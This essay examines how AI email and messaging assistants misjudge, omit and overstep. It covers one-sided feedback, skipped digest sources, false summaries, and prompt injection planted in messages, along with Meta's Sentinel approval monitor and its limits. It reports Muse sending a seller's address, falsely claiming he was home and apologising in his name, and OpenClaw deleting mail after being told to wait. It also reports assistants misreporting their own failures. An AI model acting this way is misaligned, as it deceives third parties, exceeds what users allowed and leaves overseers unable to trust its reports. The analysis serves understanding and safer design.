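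The bias is still strong when a model has to search for its evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about invented people and events. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Each model could search or open a document only three times in total before answering. Putting the misleading document first instead of the correct one made models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, they found no clear effect of order in nine of the ten.

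When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but in 43% of the trials where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69% of trials even after opening the correct document. The documents were only a sentence or so long and the limit on searches was tight, so the figures would probably differ for a real inbox. They still suggest that an assistant that reads every message in full is safer than one that looks at subject lines and opens the first few.

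Xiao and Yu also tested what happens when the user suggests a wrong answer, which is similar to a standing rule that misdescribes a message. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and it was 41 points less likely to find any document contradicting the suggestion. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 lost no accuracy. An instruction such as "strangers with deadlines are selling something" might therefore stop one assistant from checking who the plumber is, while another might look him up and find the neighbour's email.

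None of these newer experiments measures whether assistants still take the first offer that arrives. Kireyev and Xiao and Yu varied the order of a complete list, but an assistant waiting for quotes has to decide whether to act before it has seen them all.

### Mail that looks like bulk mail

Companies send recall notices to thousands of customers at once, often through the same mailing services they use for advertising. A notice about a dangerous car seat can therefore have an unsubscribe link, a company logo and a "no-reply" address, just like an email offering a discount. Notices about school closures and changes to a bank's terms look much the same. The assistant has to rely on the content to tell these notices from advertising.

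Treating bulk mail fairly is also difficult, as the long dispute over Gmail's filtering of American campaign email shows. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), Iqbal and colleagues signed up 102 email accounts for candidates' mailing lists and recorded what went to spam over five months. The share of mail that Gmail sent to spam was about 59 percentage points higher for Republican candidates than for Democratic ones. In Outlook and Yahoo, the share was higher for Democrats, by about 20 and 14 points respectively.

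Google replied that its filters respond to what users do with their mail and do not consider political party. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, told the Washington Post that the pattern changed dramatically once the test accounts began marking messages as spam or not spam. Google's reply and the audit could both be right, because a filter with no political rule can still treat two parties differently if one sends more mail, uses different mailing services or gets more complaints. The audit could not establish what caused the gap it measured.

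The Republican National Committee filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed it in January 2023. A federal judge dismissed the committee's lawsuit that August. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law.

Iqbal and colleagues could measure the gap because new accounts with the same provider start with much the same filter. A personal assistant soon picks up one user's instructions and history, so an outside researcher could test its behavior on the first day but would struggle to do so a year later.

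### Senders who learn the cues

Senders have started writing for the software as well as the reader. Tunguz (2026), in *Is This Tomasz's Agent?*, describes emails that greet "Tomasz or Tomasz's agent". *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (Digital Matters, 2026) explains to marketers how the big email services now sort or summarise mail and what senders can still control. Some of this is helpful, such as when a hospital makes its message easier for everyone to sort by putting the patient's appointment date in the subject line. But advertisers have more time and money to study the cues than a plumber does, and a cue becomes less useful to the assistant the more they copy it.

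A personal tone may be losing its value as a cue. Fast Company reports that an AI agent emailed the researcher Henry Shevlin a fairly sophisticated discussion of one of his recent papers. A few years ago, such an email from a stranger would almost certainly have come from a person who had spent an hour on the paper. The agent said it was an AI, but Sloan considers the customised promotions dishonest because so much effort goes into making them seem personal.

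Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller can gain by writing for a model. They gave an AI system the sales figures for eight competing products and asked it to rewrite the description of one without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the cases, the new description made no significant difference. In the rest, it often helped a great deal, raising market share by as much as almost 24 percentage points. The average gain was between about three and six points, depending on which model chose the product. These results came from a single attempt, and a seller who tested many versions might do better, at least until competitors did the same.

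Some senders will lie. Bansal and colleagues had businesses in their market add false credentials, invented reviews or warnings about competitors to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these tactics, but some of the smaller models paid the dishonest businesses more.

A message can also contain text that the assistant mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as *prompt injection*. This attack is possible because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the message as text, and may fail to distinguish them. In the same experiment, planted instructions often diverted all the payments that GPT-4o and two smaller models made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again resisted, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly vulnerable to the stronger version of the attack.

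*Agentic Email* (2026) describes assistants that read all of a user's mail. Anyone who knows the user's address can send text to such an assistant, including instructions it might follow. Holding back strangers' messages until the user approves them would reduce this risk, because the assistant can't follow instructions in a message it hasn't opened. But if a plumber she hasn't dealt with before writes while she is on a flight, nobody will read the message until she lands.

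## Why the user does not find out

If an assistant interrupts its user with an advertisement for sofas, she sees the mistake and can correct it, but if it archives the plumber's message, she doesn't know there is anything to correct. Programmers call this *one-sided feedback* because she and the assistant learn whether a decision was right only for the messages it showed her.

### What the user can judge

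The assistant in the running example shows the user an average of 6.9 messages a day, of which 4.9 (71%) matter. It misses one important message every ten days, or about 36 a year. A much worse assistant might miss one a day, or 365 a year. It would show her six messages a day, of which four (67%) mattered, so the two assistants would look almost the same to her.

She can avoid this by also reading the inbox, as Siegler did at first. He stopped after a few months, so what he knows about misses comes from the versions he was checking then. Companies update these products often, and if an update made one of his assistants drop more mail, he would see only a slightly shorter morning summary.

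Sometimes the user learns of a miss from the sender. A friend who gets no answer may ask again, and in the Florida case the other side's paralegal eventually contacted the lawyers about the unpaid fees. But a plumber with a free slot is more likely to offer it to another customer than to ask again, and a company that has emailed thousands of car-seat owners won't notice that one of them did nothing. The user therefore hears mostly about misses involving people who know her well enough to follow up, and the assistant is least likely to misjudge those people.

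### How a sender disappears

Suppose an assistant learns from its user's reactions. It starts by assuming that each new sender has a 3% chance of writing something important, halves that figure whenever she dismisses one of the sender's messages, and doubles it whenever she acts on one. It shows her messages only from senders whose figure is above 2%.

A new school nurse writes to all parents about head lice. The user dismisses the message, and the nurse's figure drops to 1.5%. A week later the nurse writes that the child's inhaler is almost empty, and the assistant archives the message. One dismissal was weak evidence about the nurse, but the assistant will archive everything else she sends too, because only a surfaced message can change the figure.

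The user does correct the opposite mistake, which is showing her a message she doesn't want. If the assistant starts a sofa shop at 3%, she sees one advertisement, dismisses it, and never sees another. Her corrections therefore remove false alarms but not misses. The assistant seems to her to be improving because it interrupts her less and less.

The mistake can get worse if the software treats a lack of reaction as evidence. Gmail's Priority Inbox also learned from what users opened, but they could still see and open the messages it underrated. If an assistant archived the nurse's messages and then learned from the same signal, it would count each message as unopened and halve the nurse's figure. After five more messages the figure would be below 0.05%, and the assistant would be far more confident in its mistake even though nobody had looked at the messages.

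The feedback users do give is also unreliable. Cormack and Kołcz found that labels from user feedback contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even when the filters had learned from those same labels. A filter can recover from mistaken clicks if later clicks outweigh them, but with one-sided feedback, a user who dismisses a message by accident may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

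### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the standard mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a learner receives apples one at a time and must either taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example, because users often don't check the mail classed as spam.

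The harm from missing feedback depends on what the assistant has to learn. If every sender matters except one, the assistant can show the user everything, and a single false alarm reveals the exception. If only one sender matters and it could be anybody, showing everything would cause constant false alarms, while archiving everything would never reveal who the sender was. With full feedback, the assistant could learn the answer from one mistake in either case. An inbox in which five messages in 100 matter is closer to the second, harder case.

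The way out is to surface some messages that the assistant would otherwise archive. Let T be the number of messages, and suppose that a program with full feedback would make at most A false alarms and B misses before it had learned the right rule. With one-sided feedback, it surfaces a random fraction r of the messages it would rather archive. This adds at most rT false alarms. The program now notices only a fraction r of its misses, so it makes about B/r of them before it has learned from B. The sum rT + B/r is smallest when r = √(B/T), which gives a total of at most

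A + 2√(TB)

expected mistakes. Raman and colleagues credit this bound to later work by the same three researchers.

For the one important sender, A is 0 and B is 1. At 100 messages a day, T is 36,500 for a year, so the best r is about 0.5%. The bound is then about 382 mistakes, half of them false alarms and half misses. With full feedback, there would have been one mistake. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the best r rises to 3.7%. The assistant would then cause up to 1,350 needless interruptions, but the misses would fall from 191 to 27.

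These figures are for the worst possible sequence of messages, and ordinary mail usually leads to fewer mistakes. They also assume that some fixed rule would sort every message correctly, which is doubtful when even people disagree about which emails need a reply. Raman and colleagues proved that without this assumption, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule still grows roughly with the square root of T. Mistakes therefore become a smaller share of the mail, but in the harder cases they never stop.

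The extra messages don't have to be chosen at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable method that uses no randomness, and its bound also grows only slightly faster than √T. A developer could therefore choose the messages by a rule, which would make the assistant's behaviour easier to reproduce and explain.

### Which doubtful messages to show

*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) found that one-sided feedback could severely impair some classic learning programs. The apple-tasting method fixed the problem, but on real mail it often used more labels than necessary because it is designed to protect against the worst case.

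Two alternatives worked significantly better in Sculley's experiments, even when one class of message was rare. One was to request labels mainly for messages that the program classified with low confidence. The other was to use a *margin-based* learner, which keeps adjusting its rule until each example is on the correct side of the dividing line and well clear of it. To Sculley's surprise, this learner needed no changes, because it already tends to request labels for borderline messages.

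The nurse's case shows why it helps to surface doubtful messages. The assistant in the running example archives about 93 messages a day. If it surfaced a random 5% of them, the user would see nearly five extra messages a day, and the nurse would have to write 20 times, on average, before a message got through. If ten of the 93 had a figure between 1% and 2%, and the assistant surfaced half of those instead, the user would again see five extra messages a day, but the nurse, at 1.5%, would get through on her second attempt on average. If the assistant had already lowered her to 0.05%, however, it would no longer consider her messages doubtful, and only random selection would surface them.

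Even five extra messages a day may be too many. If each miss is as bad as 50 interruptions, all the user's misses together are as bad as five interruptions a day, so five extra messages would do as much harm as they could prevent. They are worthwhile only if the assistant is missing more than she thinks, and she can't find that out without looking. A developer can make the extra messages less disruptive by showing more doubtful messages in the first weeks and fewer later, or by putting them in a list for the user to read when she has time.

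### A digest that skipped a source

Many assistants also send a digest, a regular summary of what has arrived. This could make up for some of the missing feedback, because a single line such as "school nurse: inhaler almost empty" is enough for the user to notice a misjudged message. But the same assistant writes the digest, so it may leave out messages it misjudged.

*AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026) describes an assistant that Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, set up for his family. Cox wrote about it on the website HackerNoon in October 2026. His two children's schools and clubs had sent about 200 emails in six weeks. The schools also use TalkingPoints, a messaging app whose messages never reach email. In one sample week, the app carried about 13 announcements and three conversations with teachers. Every afternoon the assistant reads the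 new mail and the app and writes one digest. On Saturday evenings it sends another that covers the next several weeks.

On Saturday 10 October, the assistant left TalkingPoints out of the weekly email without saying so. The email would have looked the same if the schools had posted nothing there that week. The harm was probably small, since the daily digests also cover the app, but Cox counts this among the failures that mattered most because they looked fine.

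| Date | What went wrong | Could a reader tell from the digest? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | The assistant took a weekday from a message's text instead of working it out from the date sent | Only by checking a calendar |
| 10 October | It skipped TalkingPoints in the weekly email | No |
| 11 October | It sent a digest full of raw formatting code | Yes, immediately |
| 15 October | It wrongly reported that TalkingPoints had signed it out | Only by checking the connection |

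Cox has since written rules and added automated checks against these failures. Five of the first 44 digests, or 11%, were corrections or second versions. With so few digests, the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 25%. The correction rate is also a poor measure of how often the digests were wrong, because unnoticed errors don't get corrected and some of the five may have fixed only the layout.

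The 97% cut in Cross's headline is also wrong. Going from 200 emails to 44 digests is a cut of 78%, and the 97% seems to come from comparing a week's 30 emails with a single day's digest. Anyone who reads the whole article can work this out, but someone who saw only the headline in a news list would have no reason to doubt it.

### The volunteer roster

Cautious wording can also keep the user from noticing an omission. *School communication is too much, so my AI does it* (job.blog, 2026) describes a parent who has Claude read seven WhatsApp groups about his daughter's school, which together get around 30 messages a week. In the first digest, Claude wrote that he had a volunteer duty "only if one of you signed up". His name was on the roster, but the roster was an image and Claude had not looked at it.

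The sentence was accurate, but a busy parent could easily have read it as "this probably isn't about you". He could not have told from it that the answer was in a file Claude hadn't opened. The parent noticed the problem because he was testing the digest. He now instructs Claude to read attachments where it can, name any file it can't read, and include messages it is unsure about, saying that it is unsure.

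Both parents still consider their assistants worthwhile. Cox estimates that his saves him 30 to 45 minutes of reading a week. Before the other parent had a digest, he twice in one term found out about something on the morning it was due. A digest with occasional gaps may well omit less than a tired parent would miss when scrolling through a 700-member chat, although the parent who scrolls at least knows which chats he hasn't read.

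### Days without a digest

Neither assistant sends anything when there is nothing to report. This keeps the digest short and spares the user empty messages, but it also means the user can't tell a quiet day from a breakdown. Cox's assistant sent 40 daily digests in 42 days, so on at least two days none arrived. In early October, its Gmail connection lost the ability to send.

A user has more reason to suspect a breakdown when a digest is missing if quiet days are rare. Suppose an assistant breaks down without warning on 1% of days. If a family has no school news on 5% of the remaining days, about one missing digest in six results from a breakdown. If the family has no news on half of the remaining days, only about one in 50 does. That family would have little reason to investigate a missing digest, and might mistake a week-long breakdown for a week with little school news.

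*News Scout*, a news assistant that a user published for the Grok Bot service, is instructed to send a line saying "slow day" if it finds nothing worth reporting, and never to stay silent. If nothing arrives, the user knows that something is wrong. However, the line proves only that the assistant ran. Cox's assistant also ran on 10 October, and it sent an ordinary email with one source missing.

Assistants can also be wrong about their own failures. Besides the false report on 15 October, the parent at job.blog describes Claude confidently diagnosing a login problem that didn't exist. The connection had dropped briefly and already come back. He now tells Claude to report in one line that it can't reach the chats, and not to guess at a fix. Each false warning wastes a few minutes, and a user who has had several may ignore a real one.

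### Apple's news summaries

The best-known errors in automatic summaries came from a much simpler product, an iPhone feature Apple released in late 2024 that condensed a stack of notifications into a line or two. That December, a summary of three BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Another summary, of New York Times alerts, described the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for him. In January 2025, a summary named the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before he had played the final.

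The summary also attributed these errors to the wrong source, because it appeared under the BBC's name and logo and a reader would naturally believe that the BBC had written it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they could change the meaning of a headline.

Apple heard about the mistakes within weeks because the original alerts were public, many people received them, and the publishers had a reason to complain and their own text to compare. Those conditions were unusual, and a personal digest may have only one reader. If an assistant turned a parent's guess in a WhatsApp group into "School: Friday's trip is cancelled", the school would never see the line, and the user would check the original message only if she already doubted the summary. The problem would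 be worse if the assistant misreported a negotiation it had carried out for her.

### Muse's unexplained messages

An assistant can also report things that no sender wrote. In November 2026, the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Some had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for, or products they hadn't ordered. One man used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing, and one of his usual updates also said that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse, and he feared that it was sending him another person's balances.

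Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations (things a language model makes up) and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to somebody else. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Fortune, 2026), Ma wrote that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but didn't say who confirmed this or how.

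The difference matters a great deal to the person whose balance it might be, but either explanation meant that the man who received the message couldn't trust the update. He recognised the error only because he had never given Muse any bank information. A customer who had connected a Capital One account and received a slightly wrong balance would probably have believed it, especially if it was exact to the cent. The posts are therefore weak evidence of how often Muse invents things, because employees could report only the inventions that seemed out of place.

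According to Ma, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and said the resulting inventions tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. If the team member is right, some of the errors arose because the product pushed the model to start a conversation when it had nothing to report. This is a risk for any assistant that has to send a message every time. *News Scout* reduces it by giving the model a fixed sentence to send on days with nothing to report, so it doesn't have to find something interesting.

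Other employees received real information from an unexpected source. Muse reminded one woman to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked to. A colleague replied that Muse's default settings on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which contain text from incoming messages. Meta disputes this. It told Fortune that Android users must opt in to notification access, that the option is not specific to Muse, and that employees use different versions from the public. Both accounts could be partly right if people grant the permission while setting up Muse without realising that it covers their private messages.

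Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took the text from the phone's notifications instead of using the tool through which users connect their apps. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility settings meant for people with disabilities. Meta responded that Mac users must approve those permissions twice. Apple changed its operating system the same week to give people more control over the data such assistants use.

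The list of connected apps is therefore an unreliable guide to what an assistant has read. Cox's assistant read less than he expected on 10 October. Muse read more than the woman expected, and she found out because it sent her a reminder. If Muse had read her sister's message and classed it as unimportant, the woman would have had no sign that it had seen the message.

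## How one approval becomes permission for much more

A user who can't tell what her assistant has read may also misjudge what she has allowed it to do. Assistants such as Muse let her give a *standing permission*, an approval that covers every later action of the same kind. She then doesn't have to approve each one, but she has to give the permission before she knows what they will be.

### The keyboard sale

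In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers. He was curious what it would do, and said he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises a report by the Guardian, which interviewed both Robb and the buyer. On Thursday 24 September, Robb entered his address as the pickup location. Muse offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, and he chose "Allow Always".

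On Saturday a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got the reply "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, which Robb later called a lowball, and Muse sent Usman the address. Several hours later Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter.

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened next, based on Robb's screenshot of a timeline Muse gave him. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. About an hour later, Robb's account sent an apology saying that he had "got tied up and missed you completely". The apology was also false, because Robb hadn't known there was anyone to meet.

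Usman thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. Robb had assumed that Muse's messages would be labeled, because Meta owns both Muse and Marketplace, and its older chatbot, Meta AI, makes it obvious that a user is talking to a machine. "It's almost imitating me," Robb told the Guardian. The first message Robb wrote himself reached Usman 24 hours later.

Robb's statements about when he found out differ slightly. He told the Guardian he never received notice of the sale or the visit, but in an update on X he said Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had shown up. By both accounts, he learned of the visit too late to go home or call it off.

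The harm was fairly small. A family wasted an evening and Robb got a bad rating. Sataua reports that the two men eventually made amends. Robb also lives in a building with security. But Muse had no way to verify that Usman was harmless.

### What Robb had agreed to

Robb says he never gave Muse permission to share his address with buyers. He expected it to answer their questions and check with him before accepting an offer.

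Muse told him that he had entered the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies. It said it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address in its messages and had "never asked for consent."

Meta was more defensive at first. David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, publicly offered to investigate, but added that whenever Meta had looked into similar complaints, it had found that Muse was doing what the user had told it to and had asked for permission properly. Robb disputed that this described his case. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out that Singleton's reply didn't establish what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions.

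The later account supports Meta on the narrow question of permissions. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta told him that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing the address, and that the company would make the prompt clearer. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so the template and the result of the review are less certain than the rest of the story.

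Muse's explanation described a mistake, while Meta described a permission that worked as designed. Muse's explanation is weak evidence because a language model generates such text afterwards, and it may only match what an upset user already believes. Both accounts agree that Robb supplied an address and approved replies, and that nobody asked him whether the replies could include the address. If Meta is right, any seller who chose the same settings could have had a visitor too.

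Sharing the address was a defensible reading of what Robb had entered, but it was much harder to defend Muse's arranging a visit without telling him. If Robb had asked a friend to handle the sale and told him that buyers could collect from the building, the friend would probably have given the address to a buyer who had agreed on a price, since the buyer would need it to collect the keyboard. But the friend would also have told Robb that someone was coming, and he wouldn't have claimed that Robb was at home without checking.

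### What Sentinel checks

Meta's main safeguard against unwanted actions is Sentinel, a separate agent that controls what Muse can send to the outside world. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level so Muse can't switch Sentinel off.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel allows an outgoing action if a stored policy already authorises it, and otherwise asks the user to approve it.

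This protects well against some failures. Suppose a fraudster's email contains hidden instructions to send the user's bank statement to an unfamiliar address, and Muse tries to follow them. If no policy covers this, Sentinel asks the user, and Muse can't skip the question even if the fraudster has completely fooled it.

In Robb's case a policy did exist. "Allow Always" authorised Marketplace replies, and everything Usman received was a Marketplace reply.

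| What Muse sent | Type of action | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| "Yep still available!" | Marketplace reply | Answered a routine question |
| Agreement on a price | Marketplace reply | Accepted a low offer |
| The address | Marketplace reply | Told a stranger where Robb lives |
| "Yep I'm here!" | Marketplace reply | Kept a family waiting for someone who was out |
| The apology | Marketplace reply | Gave a false excuse in Robb's name |

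A check based only on the type of action can't distinguish these five messages. The harm came from what they said and from sending them without Robb's knowledge. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) describes the general risk that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting.

Meta's examples of sensitive actions, sending an email and making a purchase, are also types of action. They cover an email that says "thanks, got it" but not a Marketplace message that invites a stranger to someone's home.

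An over-broad policy is also hard to notice, because it stops the requests that would prompt the user to reconsider it. When a policy is too narrow, Sentinel interrupts her with a request, and she can widen the policy then. Permissions therefore tend to grow. Suppose a user picks the permanent option only one time in ten. After 20 requests of the same kind, there is an 88% chance that she has picked it at least once, and after that she won't get another request unless she finds the setting and changes it. A user who is tired of approving requests will pick the permanent option sooner.

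### Why a narrower permission might not have helped

The obvious remedy is to give smaller permissions. Muse already supports permissions limited to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* also mentions time limits.

Even all four limits together might not have kept Usman from the building, because they could still have allowed the message with the address. The message was part of selling the keyboard, the task Robb had given Muse. Muse sent it through Marketplace, as part of the one transaction it was meant to complete, two days after Robb gave his approval.

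Such limits do help with other problems. A permission that expires with the keyboard sale won't still apply in March, when Robb has moved to a new flat and is selling a bicycle. But these limits restrict where and when an assistant may act, and Robb needed a limit on what it could say or agree to.

He had no convenient way to choose one. Suppose a listing attracts 40 messages, of which 37 need a routine answer and three need a decision: whether to accept the offer, whether to give out the address, and what time to meet. If "Allow One Time" covers a single reply, the seller has to approve all 40, which saves him little work over writing them himself. If he chooses "Allow Always", the assistant sends all 40 without asking him. Robb seems to have wanted to approve only the three that needed a decision, and he thought he would be asked about them.

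Arntz recommends checking who can receive information from an agent, since "anyone who messages me" covers far more people than "people I approve". That would have worked here if Robb had approved Usman as a buyer before Muse discussed the pickup. Arntz also suggests meeting buyers in a public place. This makes the permission less dangerous without narrowing it, because Muse can't reveal an address it doesn't have.

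A developer could also have software check the text of each message. The seller typed the address into a labelled box, so a program could easily hold back any reply that contained it. It might miss a paraphrase, such as "the grey building opposite the library", but it would have caught the template. "Yep I'm here!" is harder to catch because it contains no private data and would have been acceptable if Robb had been upstairs. To stop it, the program would need Robb's location, or at least a way to detect that nobody had told Muse he was at home.

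### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

In its explanation to Robb, Muse mentioned two approvals, one for the pickup location and one for the replies. Neither alone would have sent anyone to his door. If he had entered the address but answered the messages himself, he would have decided who got it. If he had approved the replies without entering an address, Muse would have had to ask him for one before arranging a pickup at his home.

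The same thing can happen with permissions that seem even less related. Suppose a family lets their assistant read the calendar to suggest times, give their address to people who are collecting something, and answer messages about a bicycle they are selling. A buyer asks to come on Tuesday, and the assistant replies that the family is away until the 14th but that he can collect the bicycle from 12 Mill Lane on the 15th. The assistant has used each permission for its intended purpose, but a stranger now knows where the family lives and that their house is empty.

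Users approve permissions one at a time, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of approvals. Ten permissions can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, and no user would want to review them all. But an approval screen that shows one permission at a time doesn't help users spot the few that could cause harm.

Permissions on the phone itself, such as access to Android notifications, add to the list. These differ between devices. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) notes that the requests that worked on Android failed on an iPhone.

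Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys. The comparison describes access well, but not what happens after the user withdraws it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card, but that there is "no taking back" the transaction history it has already read. Similarly, a user can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what either has already received from the other. In Robb's case, the information had reached a stranger's phone, where Meta's settings couldn't affect it.

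### Saying no after saying yes

Robb tried to withdraw part of his permission. Constantin reports that Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He also told it to stop giving out his address, and got friends to check whether it had stopped. He told the Guardian that it sent the address to five people.

This is Robb's own account, and we can't calculate a failure rate from five leaks without knowing how many attempts there were. But he had just told Muse to stop, so even one leak was a serious failure.

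One plausible explanation is that the permission and the prohibition were in different places. "Allow Always" was a stored setting, which Sentinel could look up each time Muse was about to reply. If Robb typed his prohibition into the chat, Muse had to remember it and apply it to every new message. If the setting was unchanged and the template still contained the address, nothing else was keeping the address private.

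If this is right, a user's "yes" can last much longer than a later "no", even though she may think they carry equal weight. Telling a person to stop usually cancels the earlier permission. With an assistant, she may also need to find and turn off the original setting, and in Robb's case probably remove the address from the listing as well. This is easy to overlook if the assistant replies that it understands and won't do it again, because that sounds as if something has changed.

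An assistant could close the gap by turning such instructions into settings. When Robb wrote that Muse should never agree to a pickup without asking, Muse could have proposed a policy for Sentinel to enforce and shown it to him. But Sentinel would then have to recognise an agreement to a pickup, which is difficult because it can be as brief as "see you at nine".

### Summer Yue's inbox

An assistant can also lose an instruction that the user believes still applies. This happened to Summer Yue in February 2026. Yue, who works at Meta on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was using OpenClaw, a free assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

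Yue described the incident in a series of posts on X. She had asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting her mail anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to shut it down. Axios later referred briefly to an agent deleting files from her Mac, but her posts were about email.

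Yue attributed the failure to *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task nears that limit, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the model continues from there. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this process, and she said the summary left out her instruction to wait. OpenClaw still had the task of cleaning up the inbox and could still delete messages.

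A program that summarizes a long record of work could easily keep the task but drop the instruction to wait as a minor detail. The task comes up at every step because each new email is part of it. The instruction appears once, at the beginning, and has no visible effect until the assistant would otherwise have acted.

An assistant that repeatedly summarizes its history risks losing an instruction, even if each summary is reliable. Suppose each summary has a 98% chance of preserving the instruction, and that the instruction can't be recovered once a summary drops it. The chance that it survives 35 summaries is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. An assistant that summarizes its history once a day would then be more likely than not to lose the instruction within five weeks, and the user would see no change until the instruction mattered.

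Yue had tried the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox, and its success there made her more confident about using the assistant on her real mail. But the small inbox didn't trigger compaction, so the test could never have revealed this problem. Anyone who tries out an assistant on a few messages before giving it a full inbox could be misled in the same way.

The diagnosis is Yue's own, and OpenClaw's later reply doesn't fully fit it. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, OpenClaw answered that it did and that it had violated the instruction. It may have been able to find the original text once she asked, or it may just have been agreeing with her, so the answer, like Muse's confession to Robb, isn't reliable evidence of what went wrong.

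Her mail would have been safe, whatever the cause, if the limit had been set in the software instead of in the conversation. An assistant with permission to read mail but not change it can still suggest what to delete, and it can't delete anything even if it loses every instruction it was given. Muse lets users grant permission to read separately from permission to send. The drawback is that once the user has approved the list, she must either delete the messages herself or grant wider access. Such a limit is also too crude for a case like Robb's, because he wanted Muse to send messages and objected to only a few of them.

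### Rules, examples and goals

Robb gave Muse a job, and it worked out the replies itself. Nobody told it to lie to Usman. Vague instructions like this may also change what people are willing to let a machine do.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for higher numbers, so they could gain by reporting a six when they had rolled a two. Some reported the result themselves, and others had a machine report it for them.

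The participants who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating what it should report for each number rolled. Others chose honest or dishonest examples for it to learn from. The rest set its goal on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit.

| How people did the task | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave a machine rules | About 75% |
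| Gave a machine a goal | 12–16% |

People who chose examples fell between the last two rows. The machines in these experiments did what they were set up to do, so the differences came from the people. Someone who moves a dial towards profit gets the same result as someone who writes the rule "if the die shows two, report six", but he doesn't have to spell out the lie and can tell himself that he only asked for a good outcome.

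The experiments involved small sums, and false reports harmed nobody in particular, so the figures won't carry over directly to an assistant that writes to real people. Robb also had no wish to deceive Usman and gained nothing from the deception. The experiments are more relevant to a seller who tells an assistant to "get the best price you can" and doesn't ask what it said to the buyers. If the assistant invents a rival offer, the seller benefits from a lie he might have refused to write himself.

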